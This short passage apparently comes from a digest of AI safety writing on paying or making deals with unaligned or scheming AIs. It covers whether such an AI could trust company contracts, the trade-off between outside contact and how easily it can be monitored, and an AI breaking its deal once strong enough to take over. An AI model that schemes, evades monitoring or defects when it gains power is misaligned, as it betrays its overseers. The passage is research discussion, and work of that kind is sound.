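The AI still has to know that the contracts exist. Commenters pointed out that a company could fake them, and Nardo has no good solution. Giving the AI more contact with the outside world would help, because a video call with a trusted person is harder to fake than an email, but it would also make the AI harder to monitor. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* drew the objection that companies can't come close to guaranteeing promises about the distant future.

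Nardo's proposal and the deals in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* are both for AIs that can't yet take over. Such an AI might accept payment because it has few better options. If it later became strong enough to take everything, the payment would no longer give it much reason to keep its side of the deal.
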